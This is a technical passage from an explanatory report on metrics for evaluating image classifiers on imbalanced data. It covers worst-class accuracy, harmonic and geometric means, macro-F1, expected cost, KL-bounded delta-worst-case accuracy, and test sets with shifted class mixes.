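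Measuring accuracy relative to balanced training can still hide a failing class. *A Survey of Deep Long-Tail Classification Advancements* (De Alvis and Seneviratne, 2024) describes relative accuracy, which divides a method's balanced accuracy after long-tailed training by a reference accuracy from balanced training. When Du and Wu tested RIDE on ImageNet-LT, it misclassified every test image from at least one class, even though its relative accuracy of 92.2% on that benchmark suggests that it undoes most of the harm from imbalance.

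### Metrics that respond to the weakest classes

Worst-class accuracy is the lowest of the per-class accuracies, $\min_i \mathrm{Acc}_i$. A gentler version averages the $k$ lowest. The geometric and harmonic means include every class but give more influence to low values:

$$\mathrm{GM}=\Bigl(\prod_{i=1}^{m}\mathrm{Acc}_i\Bigr)^{1/m},\qquad \mathrm{HM}=\frac{m}{\sum_{i=1}^{m}1/\mathrm{Acc}_i}.$$

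*A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) explains how to interpret some of these metrics. Balanced accuracy is the chance of a correct answer on a random image from a randomly chosen class. The geometric mean is based on the chance that the classifier gets every image right when given one random image from each class. In the five-class example, that chance is 2.9%, and its fifth root, 49.3%, is the geometric mean. Class E dominates the harmonic mean because it contributes 20 of the 24.6 in the sum of reciprocal accuracies.

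The table below gives each metric for the example classifier, for the same classifier with accuracy on class E raised to 80%, and for random guessing among the five classes.

| Metric | Class E at 5% | Class E at 80% | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 90.0% | 90.8% | 20% |
| Balanced accuracy | 71.0% | 86.0% | 20% |
| Geometric mean | 49.3% | 85.8% | 20% |
| Mean of the two worst classes | 42.5% | 80.0% | 20% |
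| Harmonic mean | 20.3% | 85.6% | 20% |
| Worst-class accuracy | 5% | 80% | 20% |

Worst-class accuracy shows a failing class most clearly, but it doesn't measure performance on the others. Random guessing scores four times as high on this metric as a classifier that gets 90% of images right, and the two have nearly the same harmonic mean. The classifier is still the better choice, so neither metric is safe to use alone.

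The mean accuracy of the two worst classes doesn't show whether both are weak or only one is. Here it is 42.5%, from accuracies of 80% and 5%, but two classes at 42.5% would give the same result. It also depends on the choice of $k$, since averaging the worst two of five classes sets a very different standard from averaging the worst two of a thousand. The geometric mean uses all classes and is clearly higher for the classifier than for guessing, but its value of 49.3% isn't the accuracy on any particular class or set of images. With many classes, it can also stay fairly high when one fails. If 999 classes score 80% and one scores 5%, it is 79.8%.

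Delta-worst-case accuracy is the lowest accuracy over all class mixes within a chosen distance of a reference prior. Changing that distance moves the metric between average accuracy and worst-class accuracy.

A class at exactly 0% makes both the geometric and the harmonic mean zero, whatever the other classes score. Du and Wu therefore replaced zeros with 0.001 before computing the means, but the result then depends heavily on the substitute. If class E in the example scored 0%, the harmonic mean would be 0.5% with their substitute and 0.05% with one ten times smaller.

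Their ImageNet-LT results also show how much worst-class accuracy leaves out. All six existing methods they tested had a worst-class accuracy of 0%, but the harmonic mean was 1.25% for standard training and 21.79% for PaCo. These harmonic means give a rough count of the classes that failed completely. Each class at zero adds 1,000 to the sum of reciprocals, and with 50 test images per class, every other class adds between 1 and 50. Standard training must therefore have left between 32 and 79 classes at zero, and PaCo no more than three.

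### Many-, medium- and few-shot averages

Papers on long-tailed recognition usually also report the average per-class accuracy within each of three groups of classes, split by number of training images (commonly more than 100, 20 to 100, and fewer than 20). Some papers call these groups many, medium and few, and others call them head, medium and tail.

If the five classes in the example had 500, 250, 150, 90 and 10 training images, the many-shot, medium-shot and few-shot averages would be 90%, 80% and 5%. Class E's failure is obvious only because no other class is in its group. In CIFAR-100-LT, 30 classes have fewer than 20 training images. A few-shot average of 29% could mean that all 30 classes score 29%, or that ten score zero and the other twenty score 43.5%.

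One of Du and Wu's two objections to the groups is that high accuracy on easy tail classes can hide low accuracy on others. The runs by Zhu and colleagues support this. The eight earlier methods averaged 16% to 31% accuracy on the tail classes of CIFAR-100-LT, but their worst-class accuracies were only 0% to 8%.

Du and Wu also object that the groups don't reliably separate weak classes from strong ones. When they plotted accuracy class by class, some few-shot classes did better than some many-shot ones. *Compositional Attribute Imbalance in Vision Datasets* (2025) cites other work with the same finding. *Disentangling Hardness from Noise* (2026), which studies satellite and aerial images, reports that its method averaged higher accuracy on the tail classes of a ship dataset (82.72%) than on the head classes (78.21%). A team that watches only the few-shot average could miss a failing class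 with plenty of training images.

The groups are still useful because they show the effect of training-set size reasonably well, even though they can't establish that no class has failed. *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) defends them as a test of whether a method helps the neglected classes or merely stays strong on the common ones. On another dataset in the satellite study, for example, the tail average rose by 7.69 points over an earlier method while overall accuracy rose by 0.56. Without the split, that improvement would look negligible.

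Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Long-tailed Image Classification*, also object that all of these averages measure performance on one test mix, usually the balanced one, and don't show how far accuracy could fall on another.

### Precision and macro-F1

Precision (how often a predicted label is correct) also depends on which labels the misclassified images receive, so the per-class accuracies alone don't determine it. Suppose the test set in the five-class example has 10,000 images, and the classifier labels every misclassified image from classes B to E as A and every misclassified image from class A as B.

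| Class | Images | Images given this label | Correct | Per-class accuracy | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5,000 | 5,500 | 4,750 | 95% | 86.4% | 90.5% |
| B | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,250 | 90% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| C | 1,500 | 1,275 | 1,275 | 85% | 100% | 91.9% |
| D | 900 | 720 | 720 | 80% | 100% | 88.9% |
| E | 100 | 5 | 5 | 5% | 100% | 9.5% |

Class E has perfect precision because the classifier is right every time it uses the label, which it hardly ever does. The mean of the five precisions (macro precision) is 95.3%, which is higher than overall accuracy and doesn't reveal the problem. Precision matters to someone who acts on a label, such as a doctor with a positive result, but it can't show that a classifier has stopped using a label.

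The F1 score of a class is the harmonic mean of its precision and its per-class accuracy, so a class with low accuracy also has a low F1. Class E's is 9.5%. Macro-F1 is the plain mean of these scores over the classes. *FungiTastic* (Picek, 2025), a benchmark for recognising fungi, uses it as the main metric. In the example, macro-F1 is 74.2%, slightly above balanced accuracy. Because it is also a plain mean, it dilutes a failing class in the same way, and one class out of 1,000 with an F1 of zero would lower it by at most 0.1 points.

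Macro-F1 also changes with the class mix, because precision does. If the test set had 2,000 images of every class, the classifier would mistake 1,900 images of class E (95%) for class A. Precision for class A would fall from 86.4% to 40.4%, and macro-F1 from 74.2% to 67.9%, although every per-class accuracy would stay the same. Opitz calls a metric prevalence-invariant if it does not change with the class mix. Balanced accuracy, the geometric and harmonic means of the per-class accuracies, and worst-class accuracy all have this property. Precision and all the common versions of F1 have it only if the test set is first reweighted to a fixed mix.

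Papers also differ in how they compute macro-F1. Some average the precisions and the per-class accuracies, then take the harmonic mean of the two averages. In the example, this gives 81.4%, seven points more than the usual macro-F1, and according to Opitz the gap can reach 50 points. Weighted F1, which weights each class by its frequency, is 89.6% here and hides class E's failure about as much as overall accuracy does.

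Cohen's kappa and the Matthews correlation coefficient both correct overall accuracy for the agreement expected by chance. They come to 0.84 and 0.85. Both fall to zero or become undefined when a classifier always gives the same answer, but they do little to reveal one weak class among several good ones.

### When overall accuracy is the right measure

The choice of metric can change which system ranks first, so picking the best one requires some idea of what the classifier is for. Opitz reanalysed a 2017 competition in which 37 systems sorted tweets into positive, negative and neutral. The organisers ranked them by balanced accuracy, and two systems tied for first place with 68.1%. One of the two had per-class accuracies of 82.9, 51.2 and 70.2%. The fifth-placed system had 69.8, 64.0 and 66.8%, so its balanced accuracy was lower, but its worst class was 12.8 points more accurate. It also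 had the highest overall accuracy of the top eight.

Overall accuracy is the right measure if all mistakes matter equally and the test set has the same class proportions as the images the classifier will see in use. Suppose retuning the five-class classifier raised accuracy on class E from 5% to 80% but lowered it on class A from 95% to 93%. Balanced accuracy would rise to 85.6% and worst-class accuracy to 80%. But in 10,000 images, the classifier would get 75 more E images right and 100 more A images wrong. If it sorts holiday photographs and its users mind all errors equally, the original classifier is better for them.

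Both conditions can fail in practice. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that comparing accuracies from samples with different prevalence is generally not meaningful. The invented knee network, for example, had 81.8% accuracy on an enriched sample and 92.9% on an ordinary one, but it had not improved.

If the class mix in use is known, it can replace the test mix in the weighted sum. Flores and colleagues also adjust the classifier's decisions to the new prior before measuring accuracy, which shows the accuracy available after correction but requires classifier outputs that behave like probabilities. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for medical imaging, distinguishes cases where classes should count by their frequency in the target application from those where they should count equally. It adds that a user who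 cares equally about all classes may still not want a score to which they all contribute equally.

If the future class proportions are unknown, no single average is enough. Opitz recommends reporting overall and balanced accuracy together, along with every per-class accuracy when there are few classes. With hundreds of classes, a sensible minimum is probably overall accuracy, balanced accuracy, worst-class accuracy and the number of classes with accuracy at or near zero.

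### When some mistakes cost more

Some rare classes matter because missing them is dangerous. Mistaking a poisonous mushroom for an edible one can kill a forager, whereas the opposite mistake only wastes a meal. FungiTastic's *Cost-sensitive Classification* benchmark penalises the dangerous mistake more heavily. ImageCLEF, which organises image-recognition competitions, scored its 2024 fungi challenge with several cost functions alongside accuracy and macro-F1.

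The general tool is the expected cost. Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, writes it as a sum over every combination of true class $i$ and predicted class $j$. In the notation used here,

$$\mathrm{EC}=\sum_{i}\sum_{j} c_{ij}\,g_i\,R_{ij},$$

where $R_{ij}$ is the share of class $i$'s images that receive the label $j$, $g_i$ is the class prior, and $c_{ij}$ is the cost of that outcome. The prior can be the one expected in use, whatever the test set looks like.

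If every mistake has a loss of 1 and every correct answer a loss of 0, the expected loss is one minus overall accuracy. It becomes one minus balanced accuracy if a mistake on class $i$ instead has a loss of $1/(m g_i)$. In the five-class example, that loss is 0.4 for class A and 20 for class E, so balanced accuracy on that test set treats a missed E as fifty times as bad as a missed A. The class frequencies alone determine this ratio, so it may not match the relative harm of the two mistakes.

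Suppose that class E is a deadly mushroom, that mistaking it for anything else carries a penalty of 100, and that every other mistake carries a penalty of 1. Class E makes up 1% of the images, and the classifier misses 95% of them, which adds $100\times0.01\times0.95=0.95$ to the average penalty per image. Its other mistakes add 0.09, for a total of 1.04. A program that labels every mushroom as deadly, without looking at the picture, averages 0.99, so with these penalties it does better than a classifier with 90% overall accuracy.

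Ferrer builds this comparison into the metric by dividing the classifier's expected cost by that of the best constant answer. A result above 1 means that one would do better to ignore the images and always give that answer. The deadly-mushroom case gives 1.05. With equal costs, the network that scored 44.7% on long-tailed CIFAR-10 gets exactly 1, because it gives the same answer for every image. The five-class classifier gets 0.2 with equal costs, which looks fine. The metric can therefore identify a useless classifier even with equal costs, but it shows a dangerous failure on one class only if those errors are assigned a higher cost.

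Ferrer (2025), in *No Need for Ad-Hoc Substitutes*, argues that expected cost is better than the usual alternatives, and *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) recommends it for all classification tasks. The argument is convincing where someone can specify the costs, but 1,000 classes have 999,000 possible confusions, and each needs a cost. Grouping the classes makes this manageable, as the mushroom benchmark does with edible and poisonous species. *Making Reliable and Flexible Decisions in Long-tailed Classification* (2025) instead groups them by frequency and measures how often a classifier mistakes tail-class images for head classes. This suits applications where the rare classes are the dangerous ones, such as screening for a rare disease, but it doesn't count confusions between two tail classes, which can be just as harmful.

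## What is delta-worst-case accuracy, and how is it computed?

Delta-worst-case accuracy is the lowest accuracy a classifier could have on any class mix within a distance $\delta$ of a chosen reference prior. Balanced accuracy and worst-class accuracy each describe a classifier on a single class mix, and most classifiers will be used on neither mix. Delta-worst-case accuracy covers the mixes in between.

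Wei and colleagues, who call it $\delta$-worst accuracy, define it as

$$A(\delta)=\min_{g}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m} g_i\,\mathrm{Acc}_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad D(g,r)\le\delta .$$

Here $r$ is the reference prior, $g$ is any class prior, and $D$ measures how far $g$ is from $r$. Under pure label-prior shift, the sum is the accuracy on data with class prior $g$, so anyone who has the per-class accuracies can compute the metric without new images or further training.

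The idea behind delta-worst-case accuracy predates the name. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues measured a ResNet-50's error on each ImageNet class, then searched for the class mix that gave the highest overall error within a set distance of the training prior. They repeated the search for a range of distances and plotted the results. Wei and colleagues generalised this by letting the user choose the reference prior and the distance measure. They wanted a metric that connects mean accuracy to worst-class accuracy, unlike averages over head, medium and tail classes.

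When $\delta=0$, the only allowed prior is $r$, so $A(0)$ is balanced accuracy if $r$ is uniform. As $\delta$ grows, more priors are allowed and none are removed, so the lowest accuracy among them can't rise. Once $\delta$ is large enough to allow a prior that puts all its weight on the least accurate class, $A(\delta)$ equals worst-class accuracy. It can't fall further because a weighted average is never below its smallest term.

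### Finding the worst prior

The usual choice for $D$ is the KL divergence, with natural logarithms:

$$\mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,r)=\sum_{i=1}^{m} g_i\ln\frac{g_i}{r_i}.$$

It is zero when the two priors are the same and positive otherwise. To find the worst prior, we attach a multiplier $\lambda$ to the limit on the divergence and a multiplier $\mu$ to the requirement that the shares add up to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to each $g_i$ to zero gives

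$$\mathrm{Acc}_i+\lambda\Bigl(\ln\frac{g_i}{r_i}+1\Bigr)+\mu=0,$$

and solving for $g_i$ gives

$$g_i=\frac{r_i\,e^{-\mathrm{Acc}_i/\lambda}}{\sum_j r_j\,e^{-\mathrm{Acc}_j/\lambda}} .$$

Each class's share is its reference share multiplied by a factor that grows as the class's accuracy falls. The shares stay close to the reference when $\lambda$ is large, and almost all the weight moves to the class with the lowest accuracy when $\lambda$ is small. Since the accuracy is linear in $g$ and the KL divergence is convex, this solution is the global minimum. *Contextual Distributionally Robust Optimization with Causal and Continuous Structure* (2026) gives the same exponential form for reweighted data points and credits it to Hu and Hong (2013).

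Zhang and colleagues claimed in an appendix that the problem with a fixed limit has no solution of this form. Their counterexample has three equally common classes with losses of 1, 2 and 4, and a limit of 0.01. Their solver stopped short of the worst case, returning shares of 28.3, 32.2 and 39.5%, for an average loss of 2.507. The exponential formula gives shares of 28.4, 31.8 and 39.8%, which stay within the limit and have a higher average loss of 2.511.

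The only unknown left is $\lambda$, which a simple search can find:

1. Write the per-class accuracies as fractions between 0 and 1, and choose $r$ and $\delta$.
2. Add up the reference shares of the class or classes with the lowest accuracy, and call the total $R$. If $\delta\ge\ln(1/R)$, the answer is worst-class accuracy.
3. Otherwise, guess a value of $\lambda$, compute the shares $g_i$ from the formula, and compute their KL divergence from $r$.
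4. If the divergence is above $\delta$, raise $\lambda$. If it is below, lower $\lambda$. Repeat, halving the range of possible values each time, until the two agree.
5. Return $\sum_i g_i\,\mathrm{Acc}_i$.

The search works because the divergence increases steadily as $\lambda$ falls. Each round needs only one exponential per class, so the search takes a fraction of a second even with 1,000 classes. For other convex choices of $D$, Wei and colleagues suggest standard optimisation packages.

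### The five-class example

Take the classifier with per-class accuracies of 95, 90, 85, 80 and 5%, a uniform reference and $\delta=0.5$. Setting $\lambda=0.5$ gives a divergence of 0.32, which is too small, and $\lambda=0.4$ gives 0.502, which is slightly too large. The search settles at about 0.401, with this prior:

| Class | Accuracy | Reference share | Share in the worst prior |
|---|---|---|---|
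| A | 95% | 20% | 7.0% |
| B | 90% | 20% | 7.9% |
| C | 85% | 20% | 9.0% |
| D | 80% | 20% | 10.2% |
| E | 5% | 20% | 66.0% |

Accuracy on this mix is 32.8%. Most of the change in the mix is in class E. The other four classes all have smaller shares, and A, the easiest, loses the most. If the classifier got 80% of class E right, its delta-worst-case accuracy at a delta of 0.5 would be 81%.

Repeating the search for other values of $\delta$ gives the whole curve:

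| $\delta$ | Delta-worst-case accuracy | Share of class E in the worst prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.0% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 54.8% | 39% |
| 0.25 | 44.6% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 32.8% | 66% |
| 1 | 16.7% | 86% |
| 1.61 or more | 5.0% | 100% |

The curve is steepest at the start. For small $\delta$, the drop is roughly $\sqrt{2\delta}$ times the standard deviation of the per-class accuracies (weighted by the reference prior). That standard deviation is 33 points here, so the approximation gives a drop of 15 points at $\delta=0.1$, compared with an actual drop of 16.

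Real classifiers can lose accuracy just as quickly. Wei and colleagues also apply the metric to groups within classes. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, a network with standard training averaged 81.2% accuracy across the groups. Its delta-worst-case accuracy was 73.8% at $\delta=0.05$ and 57.8% at $\delta=0.5$, and its accuracy on the worst group was 44.9%.

One can also choose an unacceptable accuracy and use the curve to find the smallest shift that produces it. *Distributions or Quantiles?* (2026), on worst-case risk, uses the standard result behind this, that exponential reweighting gives the smallest KL divergence at which an average reaches a given value. For the five-class classifier to fall to 50%, the prior must move by at least 0.16, and at that distance class E makes up 45% of the images. Someone who knows where the classifier will be used may find it easier to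 judge whether that could happen than to choose $\delta$.

The worst prior depends on the classifier. Suppose a second classifier has the same accuracies with A and E swapped, so that it classifies 5% of class A and 95% of class E correctly. Its delta-worst-case accuracy at delta = 0.5 is also 32.8%, but it scores 86% on the first classifier's worst prior, which is two-thirds class E. Anyone comparing classifiers should therefore repeat the search for each one. In one set of plots, Zhang and colleagues instead tested every network on the prior that was worst for the standard network. Those plots show how much the other networks improve on the standard network's weak classes, but they could miss new weaknesses in the other networks.

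### The same δ with more classes

Suppose one class has 30% accuracy and all the others have 90%. By symmetry, the worst prior gives some share $p$ to the weak class and splits the rest evenly. With a uniform reference, its divergence is

$$p\ln(mp)+(1-p)\ln\frac{m(1-p)}{m-1}.$$

Setting this to 1 and solving for $p$ gives the following:

| Number of classes | Ceiling, $\ln m$ | Weak class's share at $\delta=1$ | Delta-worst-case accuracy at $\delta=1$ |
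|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.30 | 69% | 49% |
| 100 | 4.61 | 36% | 69% |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 22% | 77% |

The classifier does equally badly on its weak class in every row, but the score rises by 28 points as the number of classes goes from 10 to 1,000. With more classes, the weak class starts with a smaller share, so raising that share to any given level takes a larger divergence. With 1,000 classes, the prior in the table still multiplies the weak class's share by about 220. Wei and colleagues report results at $\delta=1$ for both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. These results are not comparable, because the same $\delta$ allows a much more concentrated mix of classes on CIFAR-10.

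The divergence from a reference prior is at most $\ln(1/\min_i r_i)$, as Kocuk (2020) proves in *Conic Reformulations for Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization and Applications*. A prior reaches this maximum by putting all its weight on the class with the smallest reference share. For a uniform reference over $m$ classes, the maximum is $\ln m$. Any $\delta$ at or above $\ln m$ then gives worst-class accuracy, so the five-class curve stops at $\ln 5$, or about 1.61. If $k$ classes tie for the lowest accuracy, the curve reaches its minimum earlier, at $\ln(m/k)$.

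One remedy is to set $\delta$ as a fraction of the ceiling. Kocuk does this for inventory and facility-planning problems, trying fractions from 0 to 25% for the inventory problems. In the example above, $\delta=1$ is 43% of the ceiling for 10 classes. For 100 classes, the same fraction is $\delta=2$, which gives a $\delta$-worst-case accuracy of 55%. This narrows the gap between the two cases from 20 points to about 6, so equal fractions are easier to compare than equal raw values but still not equivalent.

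The prior with one enlarged class can also be used to check published figures. With ten classes and $\delta=1$, it is always an allowed prior, so delta-worst-case accuracy can't be higher than 0.689 times worst-class accuracy plus 0.311 times the mean of the other nine. In Wei and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, all seven comparison methods stay within this limit at every imbalance ratio, but their own correction method exceeds it at all three. At a ratio of 10, for example, its mean of 89.17% and minimum of 82.22% give a limit of 84.6%, but the paper reports 86.20%. These figures can't all come from the same per-class accuracies, and averaging over repeated runs can't explain the discrepancy because the limit is linear in the mean and minimum. The method's CIFAR-10 scores on this metric therefore warrant caution.

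### Reversing the divergence

KL divergence is not symmetric. In the knee study, the divergence of the test prior (6.0% variants) from the development prior (37.7%) is 0.28, while the reverse divergence is 0.44. A paper that gives a value of $\delta$ therefore needs to specify the direction.

The reversed form is

$$\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,g)=\sum_i r_i\ln\frac{r_i}{g_i}.$$

If $g_i$ approaches zero for any class in the reference, that class's term grows without limit, so every prior within a finite distance must include some images of every class in the reference. The worst prior can approach a mix of only the weakest class but never reach it. Delta-worst-case accuracy therefore stays above worst-class accuracy for every finite $\delta$, unless all classes have the same accuracy. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey, treats the two directions as separate sets of distributions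 and calls the reversed one a likelihood ambiguity set.

The same derivation as before now gives shares of the form $g_i=\lambda r_i/(\mathrm{Acc}_i+\mu)$, where $\lambda$ and $\mu$ make the shares add up to 1 and meet the limit. For the five-class classifier with a uniform reference, the two directions compare as follows:

| $\delta$ | Using $\mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,r)$ | Using $\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,g)$ |
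|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32.8% | 30.9% |
| 1.61 | 5.0% | 11.0% |

The reversed form is a harsher test than the usual one at a limit of 0.5 but a milder one at 1.61. The difference can be larger when the reference distribution is skewed. If one class rises from 1% to 50% of the images and the other classes keep their relative proportions, the divergence is 1.61 in the usual direction but only 0.64 in the reversed one. A limit of 0.7 would therefore exclude that mix in the usual direction and allow it in the reversed one.

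Wei and colleagues use $\mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,r)$ in their derivations and plot results for both directions. Kocuk also uses $\mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,r)$. Zhang and colleagues use the reversed form in their main text, but the usual one in their training algorithm and appendix derivations. They describe the worst-class case as an infinite limit, which fits either direction, since the reversed form approaches worst-class accuracy as $\delta$ grows. The usual direction seems the better default for a metric meant to run from balanced accuracy to worst-class accuracy, because it reaches worst-class accuracy at a known, finite $\delta$.

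### Capping each class's share

A KL limit restricts the prior as a whole, so a single class can still grow enormously. Xu, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *Class-Weighted Classification*, proposed limiting each class separately. Their label conditional value at risk is the highest average loss when no class's weight can exceed $1/\alpha$ times its reference share, for some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. They designed it as a training objective, but it works equally well as a metric. In terms of accuracy, it is the minimum of $\sum_i g_i\,\mathrm{Acc}_i$ subject to

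$$g_i\le \frac{r_i}{\alpha}\quad\text{for every class } i.$$

Delta-worst-case accuracy can be computed by sorting the classes by accuracy. The weakest class gets the largest share its cap allows, then the next weakest, and so on until the shares add up to 1. With a uniform reference and $\alpha=k/m$, each of the $k$ weakest classes gets a share of $1/k$, so the result is their mean accuracy. For the five-class classifier with $\alpha=0.4$, classes D and E each get half of the images, and the result is 42.5%.

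Delta-worst-case accuracy at $\delta=\ln(1/\alpha)$ is never higher than the capped version, which limits each class's share to $1/\alpha$ times its reference value. Under that cap, no logarithm in the KL divergence exceeds $\ln(1/\alpha)$, and neither does their weighted average, so every capped prior lies within $\delta$ of the reference. With $\alpha=0.4$, $\delta$ is 0.92 and delta-worst-case accuracy is 19%, because the KL limit lets class E take up 83% of the images, while the cap allows only 50%.

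At $\delta=1$, the label distribution can be spread evenly over any 37% of the classes, so the $\delta$-worst-case accuracy is no higher than the mean accuracy of the least accurate 37%.

Caps are often easier to discuss with people who know the application. Suppose the reference is the five-class test set's mix of 50, 25, 15, 9 and 1%, and no class is likely to more than double its share. The classifier scores 90.0% on this reference mix. Then $\alpha=0.5$, and the worst mix is 0% class A, 50% class B, 30% class C, 18% class D and 2% class E, on which accuracy is 85.0%. Under the matching KL limit of $\ln 2$, or 0.69, worst-case accuracy is only 67%, because class E can grow from 1% to 27% of the mix.

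Xu and colleagues also allow a different cap for each class. If E might reach 10% in an unusual season while the other classes could at most double, the lowest accuracy in the example would be 78.2%. But someone has to choose every cap, which is hard with a thousand classes. With a single $\alpha$ and a skewed reference, however, a rare class stays rare, so the classifier's failure on it may barely affect the score.

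### Choosing the reference prior

The reference should be the team's best guess at the class mix in use, if it has one. Zhang and colleagues use the training prior. That makes sense for ImageNet, whose training set is nearly balanced, but the proportions in a long-tailed training set may reflect how people collected the pictures. A uniform reference treats every class as equally important and makes results on different datasets somewhat easier to compare.

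The choice of reference can matter more than $\delta$ does. At $\delta=0.5$, the five-class classifier scores 32.8% with a uniform reference and 71.4% with the test set's class mix as the reference. In the second case, class E starts at 1% and can grow only to 22% within the limit. Reaching 100% would take $\delta=\ln 100$, or about 4.6. A delta-worst-case accuracy at 0.5 therefore means little unless the reference is also reported.

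With $\mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,r)$, a class that is missing from the reference can never appear in the worst prior, however badly the classifier does on it, because giving it any weight makes the divergence infinite. The formula for the shares also gives it zero weight, since it multiplies the class's reference share. If such a class could turn up in use, it needs a small positive share in the reference.

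### Choosing δ

If a team has records of how the class mix has varied between sites or seasons, it can compute the divergence of each recorded mix from the reference and set $\delta$ near the largest. For scale, the most skewed mix in Khorasani and colleagues' experiment, 70, 20 and 10%, lies about 0.3 from a uniform prior over three classes. The training prior of CIFAR-100-LT with an imbalance ratio of 100 lies about 0.59 from uniform. Because a uniform reference treats all classes alike, $\delta=0.59$ would also cover the same long tail with its classes in any other order, such as with head and tail swapped.

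$\delta=1$ is a severe test. If we choose a class mix at random, with every possible mix equally likely, its average divergence from uniform is only 0.33 for five classes and 0.42 for a hundred.

When the only uncertainty is sampling error in the reference, a statistical test can set the limit. The 2024 survey cites work showing that the reversed KL set contains exactly the distributions that pass a G-test, a standard test of whether a sample fits a proposed distribution. If a team estimates the reference for five classes from 200 labelled images taken at random from the place of use, the usual large-sample approximation at the 5% significance level gives a limit of $9.49/(2\times200)$, or about 0.024. This limit accounts for errors in estimating the current mix, but not for future changes in it.

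Without records, any single $\delta$ is somewhat arbitrary, so it is better to plot the curve from 0 to the ceiling. The curves of two classifiers can cross, and then the better one depends on the size of the shift. On CIFAR-100 with an imbalance ratio of 10, Wei and colleagues report a mean accuracy of 59.2% for logit adjustment during training and 56.4% for balanced softmax, a closely related method. At $\delta=1$, balanced softmax is ahead, with 30.4% against 28.0%. The standard deviations over five runs were 0.8 and 1.8 points respectively, so the reversal is not certain, but it can't be seen from mean accuracies alone.

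### Could the worst prior really happen?

The main objection to the metric is that the worst prior may be unrealistic. Zhang and colleagues found that the three ImageNet classes with the highest error were cassette player, maillot (a kind of swimsuit) and water jug. When they plotted the worst priors for their standard network, the weight was already concentrated on a few hard classes at a limit of 1. It is hard to think of an application that would suddenly receive many images of cassette players and swimsuits. KL divergence takes no account of what the classes are, so an increase in cassette players counts the same as an equal increase in any other class with the same reference share. It also doesn't account for the tendency of some classes, such as migratory birds, to rise and fall together.

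Delta-worst-case accuracy is a lower limit on accuracy for every prior within $\delta$, so if it is high enough for the application, it doesn't matter whether the worst prior is realistic. If it is too low, the next step is to check whether the prior that produced it could occur in that application. A mix that is two-thirds class E might be impossible for one user but normal for a clinic that specialises in E. A paper that reports the score should therefore also list the classes with the largest shares in the worst prior.

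A team that can describe the plausible priors may not need a distance. It can list the priors recorded at each site or in each month, compute the accuracy under each one, and take the lowest. Because accuracy is linear in the prior, no blend of the listed priors can give a lower accuracy. However, this approach only covers changes similar to those already on record.

One can also report how accuracy varies over many random priors. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026), a study of text classifiers, gives the mean, 95th percentile and maximum of one of its error measures over 200 draws. If every class mix is equally likely, the five-class classifier's accuracy averages 71% and falls below about 44% for one mix in twenty. These figures show how unusual a bad result would be, which a minimum can't show. But they depend on how one draws the priors, and real class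 mixes are unlikely to follow such a simple rule. With many classes, mixes drawn this way also seldom give much weight to any one class, so they would rarely expose a single failing class.

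## How should shifted test sets be built, and how far can a worst-class score be trusted?

Testing a classifier under label-prior shift requires choosing class mixes and estimating the classifier's accuracy on each class. One labelled test set is enough to calculate a fixed classifier's accuracy on all the mixes. Reliable per-class accuracies are harder to get, especially for the worst class. Its score is often based on only 50 or 100 images, and the class is selected because that score was low.

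### Test mixes in use

Number the $m$ classes from largest to smallest in the training set, and let $\rho$ be the imbalance ratio of the test set. These are the usual test mixes:

| Test mix | Share of class $i$ |
|---|---|
| Balanced | $1/m$ |
| Forward long tail | proportional to $\rho^{-(i-1)/(m-1)}$ |
| Backward long tail | proportional to $\rho^{-(m-i)/(m-1)}$ |
| Shuffled long tail | the forward shares, assigned to the classes in random order |
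| Moving peak at class $c$ | proportional to $\rho^{-\lvert i-c\rvert/(m-1)}$ |
| One enlarged class | $p$ for that class, $(1-p)/(m-1)$ for each of the others |
| Dirichlet | a random mix $g$ with density proportional to $\prod_i g_i^{\alpha-1}$ |
| Changing over time | $(1-w_t)\,q_i+w_t\,q'_i$, for two fixed mixes $q$ and $q'$ |

Hong, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Disentangling Label Distribution for Long-tailed Visual Recognition*, proposed the forward and backward sets for ImageNet-LT. They built the sets by removing images from the balanced test set, which has 50 images per class. Their printed formula for the forward set lacks a minus sign and, as written, would produce the backward order. At an imbalance ratio of 50, the smallest class keeps one image, nearly three in five classes keep fewer than ten, and the total falls from 50,000 to about 12,500.

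The test set's class mix can change which method looks best. In *Self-Supervised Aggregation of Diverse Experts for Test-Agnostic Long-Tailed Recognition* (2021), standard training beats balanced softmax on the forward set at a ratio of 50, by 66.1% to 63.2%. It loses on the balanced set, by 48.0% to 52.3%, and on the backward set, by 27.6% to 40.8%.

Forward and backward test sets vary each class's share only according to its rank in training size. At a ratio of 50, the middle 29% of classes have less than a uniform share in both sets. If the classifier does poorly on one of these classes, both sets give that failure less weight than the balanced set does.

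Shuffling a long-tailed test mix can give any class the largest share. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* averages its results over 100 random draws of the test mix, which suits the methods it tests because they adjust their predictions to each mix. For a fixed classifier, the average would add almost nothing, because each of the $m$ classes has an average share of $1/m$ over the shuffles, so the mean accuracy approaches balanced accuracy. The worst shuffle for a fixed classifier can also be found without random search, by giving the largest share to the least accurate class, the next largest to the next least accurate, and so on.

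Fang and colleagues move the peak step by step through the classes and report the mean, spread, highest and lowest accuracy over the series. The lowest value is useful because it can differ widely between methods that score about the same on a balanced test. In their CIFAR-100 results, with a ratio of 100 in both training and testing, Prior-LT, which trains on blended images, scored 46.3% on the balanced test and had a lowest accuracy of 34.7% over the series. GCL, which adds random noise to the class scores during training, scored 47.2% on the balanced test, but its lowest accuracy was 26.2%. However, no class makes up more than 4.6% of the images at any step, so the series can't show the full effect of one failing class among good ones.

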